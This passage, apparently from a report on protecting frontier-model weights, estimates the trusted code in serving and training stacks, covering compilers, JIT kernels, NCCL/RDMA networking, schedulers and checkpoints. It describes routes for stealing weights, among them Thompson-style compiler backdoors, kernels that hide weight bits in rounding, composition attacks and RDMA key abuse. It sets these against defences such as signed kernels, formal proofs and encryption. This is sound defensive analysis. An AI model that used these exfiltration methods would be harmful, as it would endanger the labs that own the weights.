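All the designs for programmable chips leave the vendor's firmware in group A. An H100 has at least three small processors that run firmware signed by Nvidia, and signed firmware can still have flaws. The host's processor also depends on its maker's start-up code and microcode, and so does any isolation it provides. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with such isolation is that outsiders have no good way to audit the hardware.

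An attacker with physical access may not need a software flaw. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so someone who removes the memory chips quickly enough may be able to read the weights. Wang and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope. Nvidia's mode does not cover an attacker who opens the GPU's package and probes the memory inside. Gu and colleagues say this is difficult and would probably destroy the chip, but a state could accept losing several.

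Dhar and colleagues argue that physical access doesn't help an attacker against their design, because everything that enters or leaves the chip is encrypted. However, they exclude side channels, such as leaks through timing or power use, and the weights are unencrypted in the chip's memory while the model runs. The draft SL5 standard therefore also asks for tamper protection around the accelerator's cores and memory.

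### From 18,000 lines to 7 million

The low count for this layer, about 18,000 lines, is for Wang and colleagues' secure operating system and small driver. The high count is for an AMD GPU on an ordinary Linux server. Linux 7.0 has 39.2 million lines, including comments, but one server uses only a small part of them. The table uses a rough guess of 2 million lines, not counting the GPU driver.

| Set-up | Lines | Not counted |
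|---|---|---|
| Secure operating system and small NPU driver | about 18,000 | Arm's security monitor, decryption library, firmware |
| Nvidia GPU on ordinary Linux | about 2.9 million | CUDA and other libraries, firmware |
| AMD GPU on ordinary Linux | about 7.2 million | ROCm libraries, firmware |

The table omits the Ascend design because nearly all its trusted code is firmware of unknown size. Adding an engine of 9,300 to 33,000 lines to the designs in the table gives totals from about 27,000 to 7.2 million lines. Serving without accelerators would remove 5.2 million lines from the highest total but only the 1,000-line driver from the lowest.

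## Compilers and code generated at run time

Compilers generate most of the kernels that the driver sends to the accelerator. On many servers, they do this while the model is running, in the same process that holds the weights.

### From one line of Python to machine code

A researcher can write a layer's matrix multiplication in PyTorch as `y = x @ W`. With PyTorch's compiler switched on, the line reaches an Nvidia GPU in roughly five steps:

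1. PyTorch records the program's operations in a graph the first time it runs.
2. The compiler merges neighbouring operations, which saves trips to memory. For the multiplication, it either calls a ready-made kernel from cuBLAS or generates one in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU kernels.
3. Triton's compiler, which uses the MLIR toolkit, cuts the matrices into tiles and assigns them to groups of threads.
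4. LLVM turns the result into PTX, an assembly language for Nvidia's GPUs.
5. Nvidia's assembler, ptxas, translates the PTX into machine code for one type of GPU.

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes PTX as the lowest documented level of Nvidia's software. Everything below it, including the assembler ptxas, is closed. For AMD's GPUs, LLVM produces the machine code itself, so that path has no closed assembler. JAX programs go through Google's XLA compiler, which can also produce instructions for TPUs.

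The open-source parts come to perhaps 5 million lines, not counting ptxas. That total combines Hotz's rough figures for PyTorch and MLIR, which add up to about 4.3 million, with a guess of one million for the parts of LLVM that one GPU needs.

### Why a compiler matters even on another machine

A lab could keep all this code off the serving machine by compiling elsewhere. The compiler would still belong to group B, because it produces the code that the accelerator runs. A compromised compiler could add to a kernel a few instructions that copy weights into the output, and these instructions would not appear in the kernel's source.

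Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that reading the compiler's source may not help either. His attack has three steps:

1. The attacker changes a C compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the system's login program.
2. The attacker adds a second change, so that the compiler inserts both changes whenever it compiles its own source.
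3. The attacker builds this compiler once and then deletes both changes from the source.

The source is now clean, but anyone who builds it with the existing compiler gets another compromised one.

The usual answer, which David A. Wheeler developed in the 2000s, is to build the compiler with two independent compilers. Suppose A is the suspect compiler, s is its source and T is an unrelated compiler. The lab builds s with T, which gives a new compiler A₁, and then builds s with both A₁ and A. A₁ and A differ in their machine code because T generates code differently, but both should behave as s specifies, so their outputs should be identical. If they are, A matches its source, unless T contains the same hidden change. The method only works if the compiler always gives the same output for the same input.

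A lab could apply this to LLVM, which several C++ compilers can build, but not to ptxas without its source code. Mesa's open compiler for Nvidia GPUs, which tinygrad can use, allows a partial substitute. The lab could build each kernel with both ptxas and Mesa's compiler, run both versions on random data and compare all of the GPU's memory afterwards. This would reveal a kernel that always makes an extra copy, but not one that does so only on a rare input.

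### A compiler fault that reached users

Compilers also produce wrong code when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, one of them in XLA's compiler for TPUs.

In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely next token. The model computed probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler moved some operations to 32 bits for speed, so two parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most likely. They added a workaround. In late August 2025, they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a compiler bug.

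That bug affected an operation that quickly approximates the set of most likely tokens. The operation returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, although the same code worked on ordinary processors. The results also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that the bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

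Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. On 4 September, about ten days after releasing the change, engineers rolled it back for Haiku 3.5, and they later switched to an exact version of the operation. Judging by Anthropic's account, the bug degraded answers but exposed no weights. But a lab that reviews only source code would miss this kind of fault, and a similar fault that made a kernel write to the wrong address could be a security problem.

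### What just-in-time compilation needs

Just-in-time compilation means generating machine code while the program runs. Triton, tinygrad and parts of mini-SGLang work this way, so the serving machine needs the compiler, the assembler and usually a folder of compiled kernels. All of this belongs to group A if it runs in the process that holds the weights. An attacker who can write to the folder can replace a kernel without modifying the compiler.

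Generating code at run time can also weaken a standard defence. Operating systems normally let a program write to a page of memory or execute it, but not both, so an attacker who uses a bug to write instructions into memory can't run them directly. A program that generates code for the main processor needs an exception to this rule, or at least permission to switch a page from writable to executable. An attacker who hijacks the program can use the same permission.

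The accelerator poses a similar problem, because it has to accept kernels that nobody has reviewed. The lab could let the compiler sign them, but an intruder who took over the compiler could then sign any kernel.

Kernels compiled beforehand need much less software at run time. The machine holds files of machine code, a list of approved signatures and a short program that checks and loads the files. The memory pages that hold the engine's own code can stay read-only.

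The draft SL5 standard effectively requires this. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator itself to check a signature on all code, down to a model's individual operations. They note that on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, code verification still depends on an isolated environment on the main processor.

### What a fixed service gives up

The main loss is flexibility over input sizes. Compilers often build a kernel for one exact size, because a general kernel is rarely the fastest for every size. A serving engine's batch size changes constantly, and a just-in-time compiler can build a new kernel when a new size appears.

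A fixed service can instead build versions of its code for a short list of sizes. Nine versions cover batches of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256, and the engine fills any empty places with dummy requests. A tenth could handle prompts in chunks of 512 tokens. A layer like the one in run.c has seven matrix multiplications, so ten versions of each make at most 70 builds. Every layer can share these builds if the layers have the same dimensions. The builds can all come from the same source, so the line count hardly changes.

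Padding a batch of 65 requests to 128 with dummy requests adds little time in the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model, because reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic until the batch reaches about 150. Mixtures of experts are harder to handle, because their kernels have to read the number of tokens for each expert from memory while they run.

Just-in-time compilers can also time several versions of a kernel on the actual chip and keep the fastest. A lab can do this in advance on the same type of chip with random numbers in place of the weights.

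Prebuilt kernels are also easier to test. Anthropic's bug appeared only at certain batch sizes and changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. With ten sizes and fixed files of machine code, engineers could test every size on the exact files users would get. They could still miss a rare fault, but turning on a debugging tool would no longer recompile the code under test.

### Whether a frozen training run would suit them

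Training code changes much more often. A researcher who tries a new kind of attention needs new kernels within minutes, and a signing process that takes a day would stop most of this work. This is the strongest argument for keeping a just-in-time compiler in a training stack.

But it applies mainly to research and less to the final run. Pretraining typically uses the same number of texts, cut to the same length, at every step. Each of the seven multiplications needs two more for the backward pass, so one size takes 21 builds, compared with 70 for the service above. The optimiser and the other gradient rules also need kernels, but those stay the same at every step too. If the lab froze the code, prebuilt kernels would suit training at least as well as serving.

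Keeping it frozen would be harder. The step size and the mix of texts are only inputs, so researchers could change them freely. Longer texts late in the run would need new builds, but the lab could prepare those beforehand. A bug found in the sixth week would need a new build and a new signature. If a 90-day run needed ten such changes and each one stopped it for a day, the run would take 11% longer. The delay would shrink if the old code could keep running while engineers tested the new version.

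Reinforcement learning needs the serving kernels as well as the training ones, and the model's attempts vary in length, but kernels prebuilt for a fixed list of sizes can handle that too. So the case against prebuilt kernels in training depends on how often a lab has to change the code of its most valuable run.

### Approved kernels in a harmful order

A signed kernel can still be misused. Many programs need a kernel that copies arrays, but if a lab approves one, an intruder on the host can use it to copy the weights into the output. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and propose two ways to stop it.

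One method is to merge, or fuse, many small operations into a few large kernels. If a single kernel ran a whole forward pass and returned only a token, the host would have no separate copy operation to abuse. The lab would have to verify that the kernel cannot leak data, alone or together with the other approved kernels, and check any addresses that the host supplies. This method doesn't require new features from the chip's maker, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that it may be more complex for the lab to implement.

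The other is to have the accelerator's firmware enforce the order of operations, as Dhar and colleagues' design for Huawei's chip does. The firmware has to check addresses as well as kernels, because each task in the queue contains the address where its kernel begins, and a hostile host could load all the right kernels and then point a task at the wrong one. In Dhar and colleagues' protocol, the host chooses the addresses and sends them to the customer who supplies the data. The customer returns an authentication code for the list, and the firmware checks the addresses in the queue against that code before it decrypts anything.

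Both methods work best with kernels built beforehand. A service with ten fixed sizes could have one approved sequence for each. An engine that generated kernels as it ran would constantly need new approvals.

### Proving what a kernel computes

A fused kernel helps security only if someone can verify it. Since 2025, researchers have built several tools that check GPU kernels mathematically, largely because AI models now write kernels faster than people can review them.

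Driscoll and colleagues' tool, Volta, compares an optimised kernel with a simple one. It runs both on symbols instead of numbers, so that each output becomes a formula, and then checks whether the formulas are equal. Softmax, the operation that turns scores into probabilities in the attention step, is a good example. The simple kernel computes

y_i = exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j)

and a faster one, which also avoids huge numbers, subtracts the largest score M first:

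y_i = exp(x_i − M) / Σ_j exp(x_j − M)

The factor exp(−M) cancels, so the two are equal. Volta proves this and also looks for data races, in which one thread reads or writes a memory location while another writes to it. It took less than three minutes to check each matrix multiplication, convolution and attention kernel in the tests. It rejected the last three of seven kernels in an Nvidia tutorial because they relied on a kind of synchronisation that Nvidia later abandoned. It also found known races in two kernels from Megatron-LM, a training library.

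Volta requires all sizes and memory addresses in advance. This suits prebuilt kernels but is a problem for a paged cache, whose kernel looks up addresses in a table that changes with every request. Volta also checks only the first block of threads and assumes that the others behave the same way.

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a kernel with its short PyTorch description. AI agents write the proof, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts or rejects each step. An agent's mistake can make a proof fail but can't get a wrong proof accepted. People still have to trust the description of how the GPU behaves and the translation of the PyTorch code into Lean.

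The researchers adapted ten kernels from software that includes vLLM, SGLang, FlashInfer and Karpathy's llm.c. LARK proved nine of them correct. It rejected llm.c's softmax because of a race that ordinary tests miss, though the race is harmless, since the program discards the value it reads. The agents read between 63 and 529 million tokens for each successful proof. Nine of the ten adaptations changed the kernel's behavior slightly, such as by treating a 64-bit index as 32 bits, so the proofs do not fully cover the code that people run.

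In another test, Zhang and colleagues made single harmful changes to correct kernels, and LARK rejected all 42 altered versions. These changes imitated ordinary mistakes, but a deliberate leak could look different. LARK's theorem covers only the declared output, so a kernel that gave the right answer and also copied weights to another buffer might pass. LARK already works out which addresses each thread writes to when it checks for races, so a rule against writing outside the declared output seems feasible.

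*ProofWright* (2025) describes a system that covers part of this gap. The system also uses AI agents and aims to prove that a kernel makes no illegal memory accesses. But according to Zhang and colleagues, it proves equivalence only for kernels that handle each element separately, which excludes matrix multiplication.

Rounding leaves another gap. Volta and LARK treat numbers as exact, and in exact arithmetic

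(y + 100,000,000 · w) − 100,000,000 · w = y

whatever w is. With 32-bit numbers and y = 1, the left side gives 1 if w = 0 but 0 if w = 1, because the sum is too large to register the extra 1. A malicious kernel could use a subtler version of this to hide bits of the weights in the last digits of its output, and a proof over exact numbers would not notice. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) addresses floating-point arithmetic directly and reports errors in AI-written kernels that had passed both ordinary tests and proofs over exact numbers.

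If these gaps closed, the lab would no longer need to trust PyTorch's compiler, Triton or LLVM for its kernels. It could take the PTX from any source, including an AI model, and accept it only with a proof. Nvidia's assembler would remain in group B, because the proofs don't cover the machine code it produces from PTX.

### The price of the last bit of speed

The fastest kernels are the hardest to prove correct. In *Structured Mojo Kernels Part 1*, Riccardi (2026) puts a typical production matrix multiplication for a recent Nvidia or AMD GPU at 3,000 to 5,000 lines. Riccardi works for Modular, which develops the programming language Mojo. On these chips, software has to load one tile while it multiplies another and stores a third. One misplaced barrier between those steps can silently corrupt the result.

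Better organisation can shorten this code. Modular cut its main kernel for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs from 3,721 lines to 1,843, and the whole set of files from 14,683 to 7,634, and measured no loss of speed. Some of the reduction probably comes from leaving more work to the Mojo compiler, which would then belong to group B.

Simpler kernels are much shorter. Driscoll and colleagues verified a matrix multiplication kernel with 307 lines of PTX. It comes from a tutorial whose fastest version reaches 95% of cuBLAS's speed, but the tutorial uses 32-bit numbers and none of the GPU's special matrix units, so this result doesn't indicate how fast a modern serving kernel would be.

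LARK rejects the instructions that the fastest kernels use to move tiles in the background, as well as the 8-bit formats and the most common 16-bit format for AI. Volta doesn't support such transfers either. A lab that wanted proofs today would therefore have to accept slower kernels. Riccardi calculates that running at 85% of peak speed means buying seven GPUs to do the work of six. The operator of a highly protected service might consider that a fair price.

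### From 5,500 lines to 5 million

The low count assumes prebuilt kernels, a loader of about 500 lines and a compiler as small as Trifonov's 5,000-line project. It holds only if a compiler that small could handle a frontier model. The high count is for a server that compiles code while it runs, with PyTorch, MLIR and part of LLVM in the same process as the weights.

| Set-up | Group A | Group B | Not counted |
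|---|---|---|---|
| Prebuilt, signed kernels | about 500 | about 5,000 | Python, vendor's assembler, compiler for the engine |
| Just-in-time compilation | about 5 million | the tools that built those 5 million lines | Python, Triton, vendor's assembler and libraries |

The engine's line count already includes the kernels, but they run at ds4's speed. Matching the speed of Modular's kernels would take about 7,600 lines for matrix multiplication alone. Adding the engine, driver and operating system counted earlier brings the trusted code to between about 33,000 and 12 million lines.

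## Communication between machines in training

Mistral Large 4 fits on a single server when used only for inference. Training a model of that size takes many servers, and the software that connects them can access the weights on all of them.

### Why one server is not enough

At the usual 16 bytes per weight, training a model with 1.05 trillion weights takes about 16.8 terabytes of memory. That requires at least 59 accelerators with 288 gigabytes each. Eight servers with eight of these accelerators each have 18.4 terabytes, which leaves about 1.6 terabytes for intermediate results.

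Computation is the bigger obstacle. The forward pass takes about two operations per active weight for each token, and the backward pass, which has twice as many matrix products, takes about four more. For N active weights and D training tokens, the total is roughly

C = 6 · N · D

With 49 billion active weights and an assumed 20 trillion tokens, C is about 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations. If each accelerator did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, eight of them would need about 23 years. Finishing in 90 days would take about 760 accelerators, or 95 servers with eight each.

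Published figures for large runs are much higher. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1 405B, and the research institute Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. At the same speed, a run the size of Grok 4's would occupy about 64,000 accelerators for 90 days.

These machines also have to exchange a lot of data. Suppose 768 accelerators hold 12 copies of the model, with 64 accelerators per copy, and each copy processes different text. After every step, the copies add up their gradients. Each accelerator holds gradients for about 16 billion weights, or 33 gigabytes at two bytes each, and it sends about 60 gigabytes in a ring all-reduce among the 12 copies. With 16 million tokens per step, the computation takes about 6 seconds. A network card that carries 50 gigabytes a second would need 1.2 seconds for the exchange, while an ordinary 10-gigabit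 card would need 48 seconds.

### What NCCL does beyond adding numbers

Most training on Nvidia's GPUs uses NCCL for these exchanges. AMD's equivalent, RCCL, extends the same design, according to *Tools-CC-Bench* (2026). NCCL's source code is public, but Hu, Shen and colleagues, a group that includes three Nvidia employees, call its internal design "largely opaque" in *Demystifying NCCL* (2025). They describe how version 2.19.1 handles an operation.

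When a job starts, the GPUs locate each other and NCCL detects how they are connected. NVIDIA says NCCL searches for the set of rings and trees with the highest bandwidth and lowest delay. A tree combines numbers in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, so it takes far fewer steps than a ring when there are many GPUs. NCCL builds two trees at once, arranged so that a machine in the middle of one is at the edge of the other, which keeps all the links busy.

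For each operation, NCCL then chooses an algorithm and one of three protocols, based on the size of the data, the type of GPU and the layout of the network:

| Protocol | Delay per hop | Share of peak bandwidth | How the receiver knows the data has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | about 6 microseconds | nearly all | It waits for a whole chunk |
| LL | about 1 microsecond | 25% to 50% | Every 4 bytes of data come with a 4-byte flag |
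| LL128 | about 2 microseconds | about 95% | Every 120 bytes come with an 8-byte flag |

LL128 works only if the hardware never splits or reorders a 128-byte write. NCCL turns it off where this isn't guaranteed, because a split or reordered write could corrupt data.

NCCL splits each operation into channels, which run in parallel on different parts of the GPU. Inside a server, it can send data over NVLink, over the slower PCIe bus or through the server's main memory. Between servers, it uses RDMA if the network cards support it and ordinary network connections if they don't. Some switches can do the additions themselves, which NVIDIA says can double the peak bandwidth.

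Newer versions of NCCL add more features. *PAT* (2025) describes an algorithm in NCCL 2.23 for large numbers of machines. Its first version supports only jobs that use one GPU per server, and the paper says that extending it would add another level of complexity to "already complex algorithms". NVIDIA's manual also lists functions that remove failed GPUs from a group and add new ones.

NCCL does not seem to have a published line count. A rough guess is 50,000 to 100,000 lines, all of which run in the process that holds the weights.

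### Meta's network of more than 100,000 GPUs

The largest runs have needed even more software. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes NCCLX, which Meta built to train and serve its Llama 4 models. NCCLX keeps NCCL and adds a second system beside it. Each operation goes to one or the other, so both belong to group A.

Meta connected GPUs in several neighbouring buildings into one RDMA network. A message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. NCCL made these delays worse by copying data into small buffers, so Meta's system sends data directly from its original location in memory. Together with other changes, this shortened each training step by up to 12%.

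Plain NCCL also took more than four minutes to set up its connections when starting a job on 96,000 GPUs, partly because the work grew with the square of the number of GPUs. Meta cut this time by a factor of up to 11. In early experiments, NCCL's buffers took up about 10 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on each GPU.

Speed at start-up matters because hardware fails often. Guo and Tomlinson write that failures in large AI data centres happen daily and sometimes hourly. In an ordinary all-reduce, one missing GPU stops all the others. Meta therefore divides the GPUs into groups of about 4,000, each with a full copy of the model. If a machine fails, a central coordinator signals the other groups to continue without the failed machine's group. Once engineers have replaced the machine, the coordinator lets a new group join.

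This coordinator belongs to group B because it decides which machines take part. A new group of machines presumably has to receive the current weights before it can help, so an intruder who controlled the coordinator might be able to admit a hostile machine and have the weights sent to it.

### How RDMA works

Normally, data that arrives over a network passes through the operating system, which copies it to the right program. RDMA skips this. One transfer between GPUs in two servers works roughly like this:

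1. The receiving program registers a block of memory. The driver fixes the block in place and tells the network card where it is, and the program gets an access key.
2. The receiver sends the block's address and the key to the sender.
3. The sender's processor puts a request in its own card's queue, with the address of the data, the remote address and the key.
4. The sender's card reads the data and sends it in packets.
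5. The receiver's card checks the key and the address range, writes the data into memory and signals that it has finished.

If the network card and the GPU are connected to the same PCIe switch, NCCL can register GPU memory directly, so the data never passes through the server's main memory.

This is fast, but only the card checks incoming writes, so an attacker who replaces its firmware can ignore the keys. Many servers have an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory a device can reach, but traffic between a card and a GPU on the same PCIe switch may bypass it. The firmware therefore belongs to group A even if the operating system has no flaws.

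The method also requires trust in other machines. Si and colleagues describe one operation in which each GPU sends the address and key of a memory region to every other GPU in its group, so that any of them can write to it at any time. An intruder on one machine gets all these keys. The other machines usually run the same software, so they don't add to the line count, but an intruder could start on any of the 96 servers in the example run.

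How much memory an intruder can reach depends on what the program registers. NCCL normally registers only its own buffers and copies data in and out of them. Meta's faster method registers the memory that PyTorch has allocated, in large segments, so the card may also be able to access other data in the same segment, possibly including weights.

Training often sends the weights across the network. In Meta's set-up, each GPU stores only a slice of the weights and fetches the rest of each layer from other GPUs when needed. Someone who takes over one server, or reads the traffic on enough of its links, could gradually collect the whole model.

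### Attacks on RDMA and encrypted links

RDMA's designers assumed a trusted network. The access key is only 32 bits long, and by default the key and the data travel unencrypted. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) found weaknesses in both the design of InfiniBand, a common type of RDMA network, and the cards that implement it. Attackers on the network or on another machine could inject packets under a false identity and access memory without permission.

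Encryption that also detects tampering would stop most attacks from the network, but it does little against an intruder on a machine that holds the keys.

The main difficulty with encrypting this traffic is speed. A server with eight cards can send 400 gigabytes a second. If one processor core encrypts about 5 gigabytes a second, encrypting all of that traffic would fully occupy 80 cores. Huawei's Ascend chips can encrypt at most 6.1 gigabytes a second. At that rate, the 60-gigabyte exchange would take about 10 seconds, longer than the 6-second training step it is part of. Encryption therefore needs dedicated hardware. Some network cards already have it, and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs can encrypt their NVLink traffic.

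The amount of trusted code depends on where the encryption happens:

- If each card encrypts only as far as the next switch, the switches and their firmware stay in group A.
- If the cards encrypt all the way to each other, the switches move to group C, but the cards' firmware stays in group A.
- If the accelerators encrypt the data themselves, the cards move to group C too.

Only the last option removes the network hardware from the trusted code base, and Thiergart and colleagues ask for it in the draft SL5 standard. It also rules out using switches to do additions, because they can't add encrypted numbers.

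Links between buildings are harder to protect. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept traffic between data centres that train a model together, but their recommendations include no specific measure for RDMA. The draft SL5 standard lets facilities on the wider protected network connect through two consecutive encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even this would keep a state out over long distances.

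The draft requires a Weight Enclave to stay in one building, so a network like Meta's would break the rule. The example run would comply, because its 96 servers fit easily in one building.

### A library for one fixed layout

A lab that always trains on the same machines could leave out much of what NCCL does. NVIDIA's *Fast Multi-GPU collectives with NCCL* describes an early version that did much less. It used only rings, worked inside one server and needed only standard C++ and CUDA libraries. *Optimized Broadcast for Deep Learning Workloads on Dense-GPU InfiniBand Clusters* (2017) reports that the public version was still limited to one server.

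In the 768-accelerator example, each copy of the model occupies eight servers. Each server could hold an eighth of the layers, with the experts spread over its own GPUs. Tokens would then move between experts over NVLink, leaving only two kinds of traffic between servers. Within a copy, each server passes its results to the next one, and gradients come back the other way. Between copies, GPUs that hold the same weights form rings of 12 and add up their gradients.

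The library would need a ring all-reduce, a simple send operation and code to set up the connections. It would read the addresses of all the machines from a signed file, so it wouldn't need code to discover them. All messages are large, so one protocol would be enough.

This layout also reduces what each machine has to expose. Each GPU exchanges data with only four GPUs in other servers, two in its own copy and two in its ring. It can register a few fixed buffers that those GPUs can write to but not read from. The weights don't have to cross the network during a step, because every copy applies the same summed gradients to its own weights. An intruder could still move from one server to the next, and an exploit that worked on the first would probably work on all of them.

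Meta's experience suggests that the simplest algorithm is good enough for the gradients. Si and colleagues chose a ring with fixed-size chunks for the all-reduce between groups because it limits congestion. It was about as fast as NCCL's version and used half as much of the GPU.

The exact length of such a library is hard to estimate, but 3,000 lines seems reasonable. *HOCCL* (2026) describes a system that moves communication work off the GPU's cores. It has more than 3,000 lines of C++, plus about 1,000 to connect it to PyTorch. Those counts leave out the NCCL code it extends, which also runs, but a fixed library has fewer jobs to do.

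Users can switch from NCCL to *HOCCL* by changing one environment variable. This is convenient for researchers, but unlike a fixed library, it lets anything that can change the variable also change which code handles the weights.

### What the fixed layout would lose

NCCL-based training software is designed to send gradients while the GPUs are still computing. If the small library waited for the exchange to finish, each step would take 7.3 seconds instead of 6.1, and the run would take about 20% longer. A lab could recover some of that time by sending one layer's gradients while computing another's, but this would require more code and create more chances for silent errors.

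RDMA is not strictly necessary at this size either. With ordinary connections at 12.5 gigabytes a second per GPU, the exchange would take 4.8 seconds and the run would take nearly 80% longer. The servers' processors could then encrypt everything before it reached the network cards, using about 20 cores per server to send and a similar number to receive. That would put the cards' firmware in group C, provided an IOMMU kept the cards from accessing any memory except the encrypted data. Encrypting on the processors would also make the security of the weights depend on the processors and their operating system.

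Losing fault tolerance matters much more for large runs than for small ones. Suppose each GPU, counting the equipment it depends on, fails once every five years. A run with 768 GPUs would then stop about once every two and a half days. If each restart from a checkpoint took half an hour, the run would lose less than 1% of its time. With 100,000 GPUs, something would fail every 26 minutes, before the previous restart had finished, so the run could not work without some way to carry on after a failure.

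The small library is therefore realistic for a run with hundreds of accelerators, and probably for a few thousand. At the scale of Grok 4 or Llama 4, a lab would also need at least something like Meta's coordinator.

### From 8,000 lines to 100,000

The low count must also include a network driver, because the 17,000-line secure operating system counted earlier has none for RDMA. A driver for one type of card might take 5,000 lines, though this is a guess. The earlier guess of 2 million lines for ordinary Linux already includes such drivers.

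| Set-up | Lines | Not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed layout with one type of card | about 8,000 | Firmware of cards and switches |
| NCCL on ordinary Linux | up to about 100,000 | Additions such as Meta's, RDMA libraries, firmware |

The code for communication between machines increases the smallest stack counted so far from 33,000 lines to about 41,000. The largest stays at about 12 million lines.

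## Schedulers, checkpoints and storage in training

The example run with 768 accelerators also needs software that starts a process for each of them, detects when a machine fails and restarts the run from saved data. Most of this software does not need the weights, but much of it can read them on an ordinary cluster.

### What Slurm, Kubernetes and Ray do

Slurm is a scheduler from the world of supercomputing. SchedMD's *Overview* lists its three functions: giving users access to machines, starting and monitoring work on them, and managing the queue of waiting jobs. In the example run, this would work roughly as follows:

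1. An engineer submits a job that asks for 96 servers.
2. A central controller reserves 96 working machines.
3. An agent on each machine starts eight processes, one per accelerator, and tells each its number and how to find the others.
4. The agents report to the controller. If a machine stops answering, the controller ends the job and can put it back in the queue.
5. The job starts again on working machines and loads the latest checkpoint.

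Kubernetes does similar work for containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs. An engineer describes what should be running, and Kubernetes starts and stops containers until the cluster matches the description. Guo and Tomlinson write that Slurm is common in AI clusters built like supercomputers, while operators of virtualised clusters increasingly choose Kubernetes. Ray often runs on top of Slurm or Kubernetes and lets a Python program run functions on many machines. This is useful in reinforcement learning, where the trainer, the serving engine and the tests have to work together.

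| Software | Lines | Changes in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Slurm | 551,384 (September 2025) | 5,615 |
| Kubernetes | nearly 2 million (December 2018) | 52,464 |
| Ray | no published count | 5,151 |

The Slurm count and the numbers of changes come from Open Hub, a site that tracks open-source projects. DragonFly BSD's *slurm 20.02.7* lists 566,009 lines in an older version's main source folder, excluding the test suite, so Slurm's size seems fairly stable. The Kubernetes total, from EnterpriseTech's *Kubernetes Project Showing Signs of Maturity* (2018), includes generated files and is nearly eight years old.

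The central controller decides what runs, so it belongs to group B. The agents normally have administrator rights on every machine and could read the training program's memory, which puts them in group A. Ray's code is in group A too, because it runs in the same processes as the functions it starts.

### How often training stops

Large runs need this software mainly because hardware fails often. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of them, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), and automatic recovery still kept more than 90% of training time productive.

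A newer training job at Meta, on about 32,000 GPUs, was interrupted somewhat less often than Llama 3's. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for this job. Llama 3's rate was about 3.8, with eight GPUs per server. Faulty GPU memory was the most common cause in the newer job, at 22.9% of interruptions.

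| Job | GPUs | Productive share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (Meta, 2024) | 16,384 | over 90% |
| Three-month job (ByteDance, 2025) | 9,600 | up to 97% |
| Recurring job (Meta, 2026) | about 32,000 | 95% to 97% |
| If every GPU stops after a failure (Meta, 2026) | about 100,000 | 44% |
| If only the affected group stops (Meta, 2026) | about 100,000 | 80% |

The last two rows assume a failure every 18 minutes. If all the GPUs stop and a restart takes ten minutes, only eight of every 18 minutes remain for training. Applying the rate from the 32,000-GPU job would give a failure about every 50 minutes, so either larger clusters have more failures per server or the 18-minute estimate is too short.

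The example run is far smaller. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, its 96 servers would stop about once every 4.5 days, or 20 times in 90 days. The share of time it loses is roughly

(τ/2 + R) / M

where τ is the time between checkpoints, R is the time a restart takes and M is the time between failures. On average, a failure destroys half an interval's work. If τ and R are both half an hour, the loss is about 0.7%.

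Engineers also stop runs on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) attributes 17.3% of incidents on the company's platform to deliberate changes to code or data. Failures and deliberate changes split one job on 1,000 GPUs into 28 separate runs in ten days. A 90-day run could therefore need far more than the ten code changes assumed earlier for prebuilt kernels. ByteDance saves time by holding some changes back until the next failure, when training has to stop anyway. A secure lab could do the same with signed versions of its code.

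### A 12.6-terabyte checkpoint

Of the 16 bytes per weight that training keeps in memory, a checkpoint needs only 12, because the program can recompute the gradient and the 16-bit copy of the weight. For the example model, the size is

1.05 × 10¹² × 12 bytes = 12.6 terabytes

Wan and colleagues say that training runs typically save a checkpoint every 30 minutes or every 100 steps. Meta's 100-step interval also comes to about half an hour, because its steps take around 20 seconds. At one every half hour, a 90-day run writes 4,320 checkpoints, or 54 petabytes. If the lab keeps one a day plus the latest three, it needs about 1.2 petabytes of storage.

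All 12 copies of the model contain the same state, so each of the 96 servers can save a different part of the checkpoint, about 131 gigabytes. Training pauses for less than a second while the accelerators copy this data to the server's main memory at 50 gigabytes a second each. It then continues while an ordinary 10-gigabit network card sends the data to storage, which takes just under two minutes.

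By then the weights are in many places. Besides the 12 copies on the accelerators, every server holds pieces in its main memory. Storage systems keep spare data in case drives fail. If that adds 50%, the saved checkpoints fill about five servers, each with 360 terabytes of drives. Guo and Tomlinson describe several layers of storage, from drives inside the computing machines to shared file systems and object storage, and any of these may hold another copy. ByteDance also backs up the state at every step on other machines in the run, so a restart doesn't have to wait for remote storage.

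If these copies are unencrypted, a thief who breaks into the storage system gets the whole model without touching an accelerator.

### Which layers need unencrypted weights

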